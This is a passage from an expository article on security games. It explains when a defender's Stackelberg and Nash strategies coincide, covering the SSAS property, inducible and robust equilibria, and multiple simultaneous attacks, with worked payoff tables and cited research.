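| Cover 1 | u | v | v |
| Cover 2 | v | 2u | v |
| Cover 3 | v | v | 3u |

All the entries off the diagonal equal v. If each entry were the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column, the three row numbers would have to be equal, and so would the three column numbers. All nine entries would then be the same. This would require u = 2u = 3u, which is impossible for positive u.

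Moulin and Vial's test allows only one multiplier per player. The proof for security games requires a different multiplier for each target and compensates for the differences by changing the attack probabilities. This works because each attack is on a single target, where both players' payoffs depend on the same coverage probability.

Security games also fall outside the class of weakly unilaterally competitive games, in which commitment has no value. Suppose that target 1 gives the defender 1 if it is covered and 0 if not, and gives the attacker 0 if it is covered and 1 if not. Target 2 gives each player 2 more than target 1 does in the same case. An attacker who switches from target 1 to target 2 then makes both players better off, whichever target is guarded.

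### Nash strategies and minimax strategies

Define the attacker's best payoff against coverage c as

E(c) = maxᵢ [Au(i) − cᵢ × ΔA(i)],

and let E* be the lowest value of E(c) that the defender can achieve. A minimax strategy is one that achieves E*. In a zero-sum game, the minimax theorem makes the defender's Nash strategies and minimax strategies the same. The attacker has the same payoffs in the original game and in its zero-sum counterpart, so a strategy that is minimax in one is minimax in the other.

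If (c, a) is an equilibrium of the original game, rescaling a gives an equilibrium of the zero-sum game in which the defender still plays c, so c is a minimax strategy. Conversely, if c is a minimax strategy, the zero-sum game has an equilibrium (c, b), and undoing the rescaling turns b into an attacker strategy a such that (c, a) is an equilibrium of the original game. *In a security game, the defender's Nash strategies are therefore exactly her minimax strategies.* The attacker's expected utility is also E* in every equilibrium, since he always plays a best response to a minimax strategy.

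The formula for E(c) does not contain the defender's payoffs, so she can find her Nash strategies from the attacker's payoffs and the feasible assignments without knowing her own payoffs. If a guard at target 1 in the running example reduced the damage by 6 instead of 1, her coverage would stay at (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), and only the attack probabilities would change, to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. An error about the attacker's payoffs, however, can give her the wrong coverage. If he valued an unguarded target 1 at 4 instead of 3, the correct coverage would be (0.75, 0.125, 0.125).

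The argument so far does not depend on the schedules. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, restates it for a model that allows any fixed list of the sets of targets the defender can protect at once. This model covers patrol boats that can travel only a limited distance in an hour and airport screening teams that share equipment. Nash and minimax strategies coincide in all these games.

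The result also makes Nash equilibria easier to compute than in two-player games generally, because the defender can solve the zero-sum version instead. Xu proves that a fast algorithm for finding the feasible assignment that covers the greatest total weight, given a weight for each target, yields fast algorithms for Nash and Stackelberg strategies, and vice versa. The defender faces this simpler problem when she already knows the attack probabilities, with aᵢ × ΔD(i) as the weight of target i. It is trivial when each guard can stand at any one site, because she picks the targets with the largest weights, but it can be very hard when each guard covers several targets and the guards' areas overlap.

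### Why the defender cannot pick the wrong equilibrium

Many games have several Nash equilibria, and players who must choose without seeing each other's moves may pick strategies from different ones. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are equilibria, but if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash.

The Nash equilibria of a security game are interchangeable, meaning that if (c, a) and (c′, a′) are equilibria, then (c, a′) and (c′, a) are too. Rescaling the attacks a and a′ gives two equilibria (c, b) and (c′, b′) of the zero-sum game. In that game, c guarantees the defender at least the value of the game against any attack, and b′ holds her to at most that value whatever she does. When c is played against b′, she therefore gets exactly the value and neither player can do better, so (c, b′) is also an equilibrium.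 Undoing the rescaling shows that (c, a′) is an equilibrium of the original game, and the same argument works for (c′, a).

A defender who plays any of her Nash strategies is therefore playing a best response to every Nash strategy of the attacker. But interchangeability doesn't fix her payoff, as it would in a zero-sum game. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one resource and two targets:

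| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Target 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender's only Nash strategy is to cover target 1 all the time, which gives the attacker a payoff of 1 at either target. If he always attacks target 1, she catches him every time and gets 1. If he attacks target 2 one time in three, she gets only 2/3, but she can't do better by moving the guard, since it is worth 2/3 to her at either target. Xu shows that a security game has equilibria with every defender payoff between the best and the worst. In this game, any frequency of attack on target 1 from two thirds to one gives an equilibrium, and her payoff equals that frequency.

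### From minimax strategies to Stackelberg strategies

In the Stackelberg model, the defender's own payoffs matter in a new way because she can influence which target the attacker chooses. The SSAS property ensures that she still cannot gain by letting him have more than E* at a target where an attack does her little harm.

With this property, the defender can lower the coverage of any one target without changing the coverage of the others. Suppose she protects targets 1 and 2 on half of the days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half. To lower the coverage of target 2 from 1 to 0.8, she leaves target 2 unprotected on one fifth of the days in each half. In general, to lower the coverage of target j from cⱼ to c′ⱼ, she takes every assignment that covers j and moves a fraction (cⱼ − c′ⱼ)/cⱼ of its probability to the same assignment with j left out. She can do this for each target in turn, so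 if some coverage is feasible, any coverage that is no higher at any target is feasible too.

The rest is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that c is a Stackelberg strategy but E(c) is greater than E*.

1. Let T be the set of targets that give the attacker his best payoff, E(c), when the defender plays c. He will attack one of these, and by the usual convention he picks the one she likes best.

2. Take any minimax strategy c*. No target gives him more than E* against c*, whereas each target in T gives him more than that against c. So c* must provide more coverage than c at every target in T, and the defender evidently has the resources for it.

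3. She may not want to play c* itself, because he might then prefer a target outside T. She therefore starts from c* and lowers the coverage of each target in T until he expects E* + ε there, for some very small positive ε. The coverage of all other targets stays as it is in c*. Because of the SSAS property, the result is feasible. Call it c′.

4. Against c′, each target in T gives the attacker E* + ε and every other target gives him at most E*. He still attacks a target in T. But E* + ε is less than E(c), so each target in T has more coverage than it had under c.

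5. More coverage at a target always helps the defender when the attack comes there. She can expect more from every target in T than before, and in particular from the one she likes best. So c was not her best commitment after all.

Coverage of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the running example illustrates the argument. The attacker's best payoff is 1.8, at targets 2 and 3, which is above E* (about 1.67). The defender can switch to the minimax coverage (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and then lower the coverage of targets 2 and 3 by 0.005 each. The attacker now expects about 1.68 at these two targets and 1.67 at target 1, so he still strikes target 2 or 3. The defender's payoff rises from −2.7 to about −2.52.

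Together with the result on minimax strategies, this proves the theorem. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker has watched her can play a Stackelberg strategy in either case. It is the best strategy she could have committed to if he has watched her, and a best response to any equilibrium strategy he may be using if he hasn't. The latter guarantee depends on him playing an equilibrium strategy, and Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts Nash equilibrium as a guide to what people should do when they move simultaneously.

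The airport checkpoints have the SSAS property because each officer covers one road and could always stay away from it. Korzhyk and colleagues expect port patrols to have it as well. Air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. He could in principle travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but he would have to commit to not stepping in if someone hijacked the plane, and the attacker would have to believe him. Without the SSAS property, a Stackelberg strategy is not always a Nash strategy.

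### When the policy is unique

The theorem is stronger when the defender has K identical resources, each able to cover any one target. If no target has a covered payoff Ac(i) equal to E*, the defender has only one minimax strategy, which is also her only Nash strategy and her only Stackelberg strategy. The strategy is unique in its coverage probabilities, but different ways of randomizing the assignments may produce the same coverage.

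The proof also gives a formula for the policy. To hold the attacker to E*, the defender must cover each target that is worth at least E* to him without a guard with a probability of at least

c*ᵢ = (Au(i) − E*) / ΔA(i).

The other targets need no coverage. If these minimum probabilities added up to less than K, the defender could use the remaining resources to raise the coverage of every target a little, which would push the attacker's best payoff below E*. But E* is by definition the lowest she can make it. The minimum probabilities therefore use up all her resources and leave her no other choice. In the running example, the formula gives (3 − 5/3)/2 = 2/3 for target 1 and (2 − 5/3)/2 = 1/6 for each of the others.

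The condition on Ac(i) ensures that no target already has full coverage, which the defender could not raise any further. The condition can fail in ordinary games. Suppose she has two guards for four targets. The attacker gets 5 at target 1 if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded. The corresponding payoffs are 4 and 3 at target 2, and 1 and 0 at each of the other two. Even with a guard always present, target 2 is worth 3 to him, so E* is at least 3. She can reach 3 by covering target 2 all the time and target 1 at least two thirds of the time. How she uses the remaining third of the second guard's time does not affect E*, so she has many minimax strategies.

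When there are several minimax strategies, the defender needs to know her own payoffs to choose between them. Suppose an attack on target 1 gives her 10 if the target is covered and 9 if it is not, while an attack on target 2 gives her −2 if covered and −3 if not. In the Stackelberg model, she wants the attacker to choose target 1, so she covers it exactly two thirds of the time. If she covered it more, he would attack target 2. But covering both targets all the time is also a minimax strategy and hence a Nash strategy. The theorem shows that every Stackelberg strategy is a Nash strategy, but the converse is false, and a Nash strategy may be a poor choice for a defender whom the attacker can observe.

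The attacker's Nash strategy is unique if, in addition, no target has an uncovered payoff Au(i) equal to E*. Every target he might attack then has coverage strictly between 0 and 1, so the defender could move some coverage between any two of them. For her to have no reason to do so, aᵢ × ΔD(i) must be the same for all of them. His attack probabilities are therefore proportional to 1/ΔD(i), so the more a guard would help her at one of these targets, the less often he attacks it. In the running example, the probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 1/3 to 1/3, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

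This second condition fails only by coincidence. Suppose the defender has one guard for three targets. Attacking either of the first two gives the attacker 3 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, while attacking the third gives him 2 or 0. Guarding the attacked target raises the defender's payoff by 1, whichever target it is. She guards each of the first two half the time, so the attacker expects 2 from every target. In equilibrium, he can split his attacks evenly over the first two targets or over all three. If the unguarded third target were worth slightly more or less to him, only one of these would remain an equilibrium strategy.

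### Routes, battlefields and third players

Researchers have since looked for similar results in other models. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who places sensors along the links of a network while an intruder picks a route to a target. The probability of detecting the intruder on the way replaces coverage. Both players' payoffs at a target still depend linearly on this one probability, so the same rescaling of attacks works, and Lin and colleagues prove a minimax result for an intruder who takes a single route.

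If the attacker can send several intruders at once, the results also require the ratio between the two players' payoffs to be the same for every target. The rescaling multiplies each attack's probability by a single factor, which cannot correct for ratios that differ among the targets of a coordinated attack. Even with one intruder, the step from minimax to Stackelberg strategies is harder to carry over, because a sensor on a shared link protects every route that uses it. The defender therefore often cannot lower detection on one route without affecting others.

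In other games, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide only under conditions on the players' payoffs or budgets. In *Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider three players who move in turn, such as a defender, an insider who may sell information, and an attacker. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for every Stackelberg equilibrium to be a Nash equilibrium, and bound the distance between the two kinds of equilibrium when the condition fails. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) likewise derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a game in which two players divide their budgets over several battlefields. The SSAS property is much easier to check because it depends only on the schedules, not on the players' payoffs.

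## What commitment still adds when the two strategies are the same

In the running example, the defender's best policy is coverage of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) whether or not she can commit. Commitment still raises her payoff, from −7.2 in Nash equilibrium to −2.5 as leader.

The difference comes entirely from where the attacker strikes. Under this coverage, the defender expects

target 1: 2/3 × (−10) + 1/3 × (−11) = −10.33

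target 2 or 3: 1/6 × 0 + 5/6 × (−3) = −2.5.

In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker strikes target 1 with probability 0.6 and targets 2 and 3 with probability 0.2 each, so the defender expects 0.6 × (−10.33) + 0.4 × (−2.5) = −7.2. If she commits to the same strategy and the attacker observes it, he is indifferent because he expects 5/3 at every target. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in her favor and attacks target 2 or 3, which gives her −2.5.

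The value of commitment is therefore 4.7, and the attacker is no worse off, since he gets 5/3 in both models. As in the inspection game, he attacks target 1 in equilibrium only because the defender would otherwise move her guard. When she commits, the guard still spends two thirds of the time at target 1, although he never attacks it.

### Steering the attacker

An indifferent attacker need not choose the target the defender prefers. If he attacks target 1, she gets −10.33, which is worse than her Nash payoff. She can remove his indifference by making target 2 slightly more attractive, for example by moving 0.01 of its coverage to the other two targets in equal parts. The attacker's expected payoff then rises to about 1.69 at target 2 and falls to about 1.66 elsewhere, so target 2 is his only best response. Her payoff drops from −2.5 to −2.53.

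The defender doesn't mind whether he attacks target 2 or target 3, so it is cheaper to take coverage from both and put it on target 1:

| Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Attacker's payoff at target 1 | Attacker's payoff at 2 or 3 | He attacks | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 | 1.68 | 1.66 | target 1 | −10.34 |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | any | −10.33 to −2.5 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 2 or 3 | −2.55 |
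| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 2 or 3 | −2.70 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 or 3 | −3.00 |

The defender loses almost eight units if she covers target 1 slightly too little, but only half a unit if she covers it far too much.

The defender can steer the attacker by a tiny margin only if she knows his payoffs accurately and he notices the difference and acts on it. Suppose she assumes that an unguarded target 1 is worth 3 to him, and covers it with probability 0.67 and the other two targets with 0.165 each. If target 1 is really worth 3.1, he attacks it. Coverage of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 keeps him away from target 1 as long as its true value is below 3.33, and coverage of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 does so as long as it is below 5. A larger margin also works on an attacker who ignores small differences.

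Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study this problem for Stackelberg games in general. In their model, the follower may choose any action whose payoff is within δ of his best, and the leader prepares for whichever of these actions is worst for her. This allows for errors in her estimate of his payoffs, in his view of her strategy and in his calculations. In the running example, the defender must make target 1 at least δ worse for the attacker than his best alternative. For δ up to 1, this lowers her payoff from −2.5 to −2.5 − δ/2. Gan and colleagues prove that the loss is similarly proportional to δ, for small δ, in other games that meet a mild non-degeneracy condition. However, even approximating the robust strategy closely is NP-hard in general, whereas an ordinary Stackelberg strategy can be found by solving a few linear programs.

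How much the leader can steer the follower depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap. For each of the follower's actions, there is a largest margin by which the leader can make it better for the follower than all his other actions. The gap is the smallest of these margins. In the running example it is 0.5, the margin for target 2. The defender makes target 2 as attractive as possible relative to the others by leaving it unguarded and covering targets 1 and 3 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The attacker then expects 2 at target 2 and 1.5 at each of the others.

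*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) uses the gap to handle the case where the leader knows the follower's payoffs only approximately. The leader starts with the strategy that would be best if her estimates were right, then mixes in a little of the strategy that gives the action she wants from the follower its largest lead. If her error is small compared with the gap, the follower still chooses that action, and she loses at most on the order of the error divided by the gap.

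### Strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium has a weak counterpart, which assumes that the attacker breaks ties against the defender instead of in her favour. This weak version may not exist, although it seems more prudent. In the running example, such an attacker would strike target 1 if the defender covered it with probability exactly 2/3. If she covers it slightly more, she gets nearly −2.5, and she does better the closer the probability is to 2/3, provided it stays above 2/3. There is no weak equilibrium because she can always improve by moving closer.

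Researchers on security games therefore adopted the strong version, usually arguing that the defender can steer the attacker to the target she prefers. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2019) points out that this justification can fail when the defender is limited in how she can assign her guards. She may have no strategy that makes the target she wants strictly better for the attacker than the rest. In that case, she cannot secure the payoff that the strong equilibrium assigns her.

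They propose to rank strategies by their utility guarantee. For a defender strategy x, this is

lim sup as x′ → x of [min over t in B(x′) of u(x′, t)],

where B(x′) is the set of targets that are best responses to x′ and u(x′, t) is the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes t. It is the payoff she can secure, or come as close to as she likes, by playing strategies very near x against an attacker who breaks any remaining ties against her. In the running example, the Stackelberg strategy has a guarantee of −2.5, the full amount that the strong equilibrium promises.

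An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium always exists, and a strategy with the highest guarantee belongs to one. The leader's payoff in this equilibrium equals the lowest payoff in the interval that von Stengel and Zamir described for games with unbreakable ties.

### When steering is impossible

Guo and colleagues give an example with four targets and one guard, who can protect either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

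| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Target 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| Target 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

If the guard protects the first three targets with probability p, the attacker expects 1 − 2p, 2 − 4p and 3 − 6p from them, and 12p − 8 from target 4. At p = 1/2, the first three targets each give him 0 and target 4 gives him −2, so he is indifferent among the first three. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, p = 1/2 and he attacks target 2, which the defender prefers because she expects 50 there.

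But the defender cannot make the attacker choose target 2. His payoff there is always halfway between his payoffs at targets 1 and 3, so target 2 is never his only best response. He strictly prefers target 3 if p is slightly below 1/2 and target 1 if p is slightly above. Near p = 1/2, an attack on either of those targets gives the defender about zero, so a strategy that could give her 50 guarantees her only about zero.

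The defender's best guarantee comes from p = 9/14, where the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 4. With p slightly higher, he strictly prefers target 4, and her expected payoff is about 8.8.

The difficulty would disappear if the guard could protect targets 1 and 3 while leaving target 2 unprotected. Out of every 100 days, the defender could do this on one, protect targets 1, 2 and 3 on 49, and protect target 4 on the other 50. The attacker would then get 0.04 at target 2, zero at targets 1 and 3, and −2 at target 4, so he would attack target 2 and the defender would get 49.

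The SSAS property lets the defender do this. Guo and colleagues prove that under SSAS, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which the attacked target has some coverage is also an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender can take a little coverage off that target without changing the rest, which makes the attacker strictly prefer to attack it.

The defender cannot attract the attacker to a target by reducing its coverage if it has none. Suppose one guard can cover either of two targets. If target 1 is attacked, the attacker gets 2 and the defender 0 when it is unguarded, and each gets 1 when it is guarded. If target 2 is attacked, the attacker gets 1 and the defender 5 when it is unguarded, and they get 0 and 6 when it is guarded. The defender would like to guard target 1 all the time and have the attacker choose target 2, which would give her 5. But the attacker is then indifferent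 between the targets, and she cannot make target 1 less attractive because it is already fully guarded. She can guarantee herself only 1. The problem arises because the attacker's payoff at target 1 when it is guarded exactly equals his payoff at target 2 when it is unguarded. Without such coincidences, the defender can always steer the attacker in games like the airport checkpoints, where each guard covers one target.

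### How often the standard solution is overoptimistic

Guo and colleagues call a Stackelberg strategy overoptimistic if its predicted payoff exceeds the payoff it guarantees, and sub-optimal if another strategy guarantees more. In one family of games with n schedules, the strong Stackelberg strategy guarantees 1/(n − 1) and the inducible Stackelberg strategy guarantees 1/2, so the ratio of the second to the first grows without limit as n increases.

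Across ten combinations of settings, with 50 random games for each, the strong Stackelberg strategy was overoptimistic in 18 to 38 per cent of games and sub-optimal in 4 to 26 per cent. The games had 400 to 800 targets, three or five guards, and schedules that each covered between 24 and 42 targets. In a separate experiment with 100 targets and one guard, the defender could make only about 15 to 30 per cent of the targets the attacker's sole best response.

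These rates depend heavily on how Guo and colleagues drew the payoffs, which were whole numbers from 0 to 5 for rewards and from −5 to 0 for penalties. That allows only 36 combinations of reward and penalty, so exact coincidences are bound to be common among hundreds of targets. With payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution, the problem would have probability zero. It depends on the largest lead that the defender can give a target over all the others. If the lead is positive, she can steer the attacker there, and if it is negative, he never attacks that target. The problem arises only if the lead is exactly zero. Raising both of the attacker's payoffs at that target by the same amount raises the lead by that amount, so only one such shift makes it zero.

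The objection still matters in practice. Real payoffs often come from coarse ratings, like those of flight attributes in IRIS. A very small positive lead is also of little use. In the four-target example, suppose an unguarded target 2 were worth 2.01 to the attacker instead of 2. The defender could now in theory induce him to attack it, but she could never give it a lead of more than 0.005. Her payoff of about 50 would depend on his acting on that difference.

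Overoptimism can also distort decisions made before the game begins. Guo and colleagues warn that an agency that uses the promised payoff to decide how many guards to hire, or which kind, may end up with too few or the wrong ones. To avoid this, the defender can use a linear program to compute the largest lead for each target, then look for her best commitment only among the targets with a positive lead. Among targets that always give the attacker equal payoffs, she assumes that he will choose the one that is worst for her. In the experiments, computing an inducible equilibrium took about as long as computing a strong one.

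Aversion to risk can create a different obstacle. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, considers games in which payoffs also depend on a condition neither player knows when choosing, and players give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one example, the follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. One of his actions gives the leader 1 under the first condition and 0 under the second, and his other action does the reverse. A risk-averse leader would like him to mix the two evenly, which would give her 1/2 under either condition. If she also mixes evenly, he is indifferent between his actions and might choose the even mix. But if she changes her strategy even slightly, he chooses one action for certain, so she cannot induce the even mix that way. Sinha identifies two assumptions about the follower's preferences and payoffs that rule out such cases.

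### When the gain is zero and when it is large

Suppose that the defender has a unique policy and can steer the attacker to any target that is a best response to it. Let V(i) be her expected payoff under this policy if he attacks target i, and let V* be the highest V(i) among his best responses. As leader she gets V*, or as near to it as she likes. In Nash equilibrium she gets the average of V(i), weighted by his attack probabilities aᵢ. The value of commitment is therefore

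Σᵢ aᵢ × [V* − V(i)].

In the running example, the defender gains 0.6 × (−2.5 + 10.33) = 4.7 from commitment. The gain is zero only if every target the attacker attacks with positive probability in Nash equilibrium gives the defender the same payoff V*. This condition always holds in a zero-sum game.

It isn't enough for the two players to rank the possible outcomes in opposite orders. Take a zero-sum game with one guard and two targets:

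| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Target 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The defender covers target 1 with probability 3/4 and expects −1.5 whichever target is attacked, so she gains nothing by committing. If her payoff from an unguarded attack on target 1 falls from −3 to −11, the players still rank the four outcomes in opposite orders and her coverage doesn't change, but she now expects −3.5 from an attack on target 1. By the result of Korzhyk and colleagues on attack probabilities, the attacker attacks target 1 with probability 1/6 in Nash equilibrium. Her Nash payoff is therefore about −1.83, but she still gets −1.5 as leader, so the value of commitment rises from zero to 1/3.

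The value of commitment is large when the defender cares much more than the attacker about which target he attacks, especially if a guard does little to reduce the damage at the target she fears most. In the Nash equilibrium, he then attacks mostly that target. If a guard at target 1 in the running example reduced the damage from 11 to 5, rather than from 11 to 10, the attacker would choose that target only 20 per cent of the time, and the value of commitment would fall from 4.7 to 0.9.

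The gain from commitment also has no upper limit. If both of the defender's payoffs at target 1 are lowered by 100, her coverage and the attacker's Nash probabilities stay the same. Her payoff in Nash equilibrium falls to −67.2, but she still gets −2.5 as leader. If she tried to steer him away from target 1 and failed, she would now lose more than 100. But if she guarded target 1 all the time, the other targets would be worth a full unit more to him than target 1, and she would still get −3.

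## When the two strategies differ

The proof that every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy assumes that the defender can drop any target from a schedule and that the attacker strikes only one target. If either assumption fails, the defender may have to choose between a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy, and the wrong choice can leave the defender much worse off.

### Guards who must cover two targets together

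Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and four targets. The guard can cover targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, but cannot cover only one target in a pair.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Target 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

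Let p be the probability that the guard covers the first pair. The attacker expects 5 − 3p at target 1 and 4 − p at target 2, so he prefers target 1 if p is below 1/2 and target 2 if p is above 1/2. He never attacks targets 3 and 4, which give him at most 1.

The defender would much rather have the attacker choose target 1. As leader, she sends the guard to the first pair with probability p = 1/2 and to the second pair otherwise. The guard achieves nothing at the second pair, but covering the first pair more often would drive the attacker to target 2. At p = 1/2, the attacker expects 3.5 from either target. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in the defender's favor and attacks target 1, so she gets 9.5.

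In the Nash model, the defender cannot influence where the attacker strikes. He will attack target 1 or target 2, and a guard on the first pair adds 1 to her payoff either way, so she always covers that pair. He then expects 2 at target 1 and 3 at target 2, so he attacks target 2 and she gets −2. Commitment is worth 11.5 to her in this game, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that other payoffs can make the difference arbitrarily large.

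Nash strategies are still minimax strategies here, because always covering the first pair holds the attacker's payoff to 3, the lowest the defender can impose. But the leader's policy gives the attacker 3.5, so it is not a minimax strategy.

With the SSAS property, she would have no reason to allow him the extra half unit. She could cover target 2 all the time and leave target 1 out on one day in three. His expected payoff would then be 3 at either target, she could steer him to target 1 by covering it very slightly less, and she would get about 9.67. That policy is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy. She cannot use it with fixed pairs, because lowering the coverage of target 1 also lowers that of target 2.

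### Two attacks at once

Terrorists sometimes strike several places at once, and Korzhyk cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Mumbai in 2008. To model this, he and his colleagues let the attacker choose a fixed number of different targets, and they add up the payoffs. The attacker chooses all the targets together, unlike someone who keeps trying to jailbreak one AI model and can learn from each attempt. Each guard covers a single target, so the SSAS property holds.

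In the running example, a guard reduces the defender's loss from 11 to 10 at target 1 and from 3 to 0 at each of the other two. Now suppose the attacker strikes two of the three targets.

As leader, the defender mainly wants to keep the attacker away from target 1. Its coverage must therefore exceed that of each other target by at least 1/2, as it did against a single attack. She also wants as much coverage as possible on targets 2 and 3, so her best policy is again (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The attacker is then indifferent among the targets and strikes 2 and 3. The defender expects −2.5 from each attack, or −5 in total.

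In the Nash model, the defender never guards target 1. The attacker can strike it at most once, so at least one attack on average falls on targets 2 and 3, and one of those two is attacked with probability 1/2 or more. A guard there is worth at least 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to her, while a guard at target 1 is worth at most 1. She therefore guards targets 2 and 3 with probability 1/2 each, which gives coverage (0, 1/2, 1/2). The attacker always strikes the unguarded target 1 and chooses evenly between the other two. She loses 11 from the first attack and 1.5 on average from the second, so her expected payoff is −12.5.

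When there was only one attack, the defender guarded target 1 even in Nash equilibrium because the attacker struck it three times as often as either of the others. An attacker who hits two different targets cannot favor target 1 that heavily. The defender's only remaining reason to guard it is deterrence, which works only if the attacker knows her policy and she cannot abandon it.

Commitment now hurts the attacker as well. In Nash equilibrium he gets 4, with 3 coming from target 1 and 1 from the second attack. When the defender commits, he gets only about 3.33. With a single attack, he got 5/3 in both models.

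A defender who uses the leader's policy against an attacker playing his Nash strategy gets −12.83 instead of −12.5. If she uses the Nash policy and he observes it, she gets −12.5 when she could have had −5. In the four-target game, the first mistake lowers her payoff by 0.5 and the second by 11.5. The two losses need not be this unequal in other games, because the loss from the first mistake depends on how much damage the guard could have prevented elsewhere. In both of these games, a guard prevents little.

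### How the policies can change

The number of attacks can change the leader's policy, the Nash policy or both. Korzhyk and colleagues found an example of every possible pattern, each with one guard:

| Game | One attack, either model | Two attacks, leader | Two attacks, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical targets | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Only two targets, so he strikes both | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
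| The running example | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| One target that he always strikes | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| One disastrous target, unequal losses at the others | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |

In the game with a target that he always strikes, the leader diverts only the second attack. The payoffs are:

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
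|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 6 |
| Target 2 | −9 | −10 | 2 | 4 |
| Target 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Target 1 gives the attacker at least 5, more than he can get anywhere else, so he always uses one of his two attacks on it. A guard there reduces the defender's loss by 2, compared with 1 at any other target, so in the Nash model she always guards target 1. The attacker then uses his second attack on target 2, and she loses 10.

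As leader, the defender moves the guard to target 2 half the time. This lowers the attacker's expected payoff there from 4 to 3, the same as at the unguarded target 3, and he switches to target 3. She loses 1 on average at target 1 and 1 at target 3, so she gets −2 instead of −10.

### When equivalence survives several attacks

Korzhyk and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the two strategies to coincide when the attacker strikes L targets. Suppose that the SSAS property holds and that the same policy is a Stackelberg strategy against one attack and against L attacks. By the theorem, this policy belongs to a Nash equilibrium of the game with one attack, in which the attacker strikes target i with some probability aᵢ. *If L × aᵢ is at most 1 for every target, the policy is also a Nash strategy against L attacks.*

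Multiplying all the attack probabilities by L proves this. The attacker's payoff from each target does not change, so he is still choosing the best targets. The value of a guard rises by the same factor at every target, so the defender has no new reason to move a guard. The limit of 1 is necessary because the attacker cannot strike a target with probability above 1.

In the running example, a₁ is 0.6, so doubling it gives 1.2 and the condition fails. It would hold if a guard at target 1 reduced the damage by at least 1.5 instead of 1, because a single attack would then fall there at most half the time. For instance, if the guard reduced the damage from 11 to 5, the attacker would strike the three targets with probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 in the Nash equilibrium with two attacks. The defender would use (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) in both models, and commitment would raise her payoff from −6.8 to −5.

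The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the game with only two targets, the condition fails because the leader's policy changes when the attacker gains a second attack. The two strategies still coincide, though, because the attacker has no choice left for the leader to influence.

Lin and colleagues, in their 2026 model of intruders in a network, obtain a bound on the value of commitment when the attacker can send several intruders. They assume that the ratio ΔD(i)/ΔA(i), the defender's stake in coverage divided by the attacker's, is the same number λ at every target. The sum of her payoff and λ times his then depends only on which targets he strikes and not on how she defends them. Call this sum C. If commitment changes the attack, then

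(her gain) + λ × (his gain) = C after commitment − average C in Nash equilibrium.

Lin and colleagues show that neither gain can be negative under this assumption. Her gain is therefore at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of C.

The same reasoning applies to guards. If a guard at target 1 in the running example reduced the damage from 11 to 8, the ratio would be 3/2 at every target. Target 1 would contribute −6.5 to C and the others nothing, so commitment could be worth at most 6.5. It would be worth 4.33, because the attacker would strike target 1 with probability 2/3 in equilibrium but never when the defender commits. If every target contributes zero to C, the defender's payoff is always −λ times the attacker's, and commitment has no value.

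### How often the strategies differ in random games

Korzhyk and colleagues also ran simulations to see how common these cases are. They varied the number of guards, attacks, schedules and targets per schedule, and generated 1,000 games with ten targets for each combination. The payoffs were random whole numbers from −10 to 10, chosen so that coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker. For each game they computed a Stackelberg strategy, then used a linear program to look for an attacker strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it.

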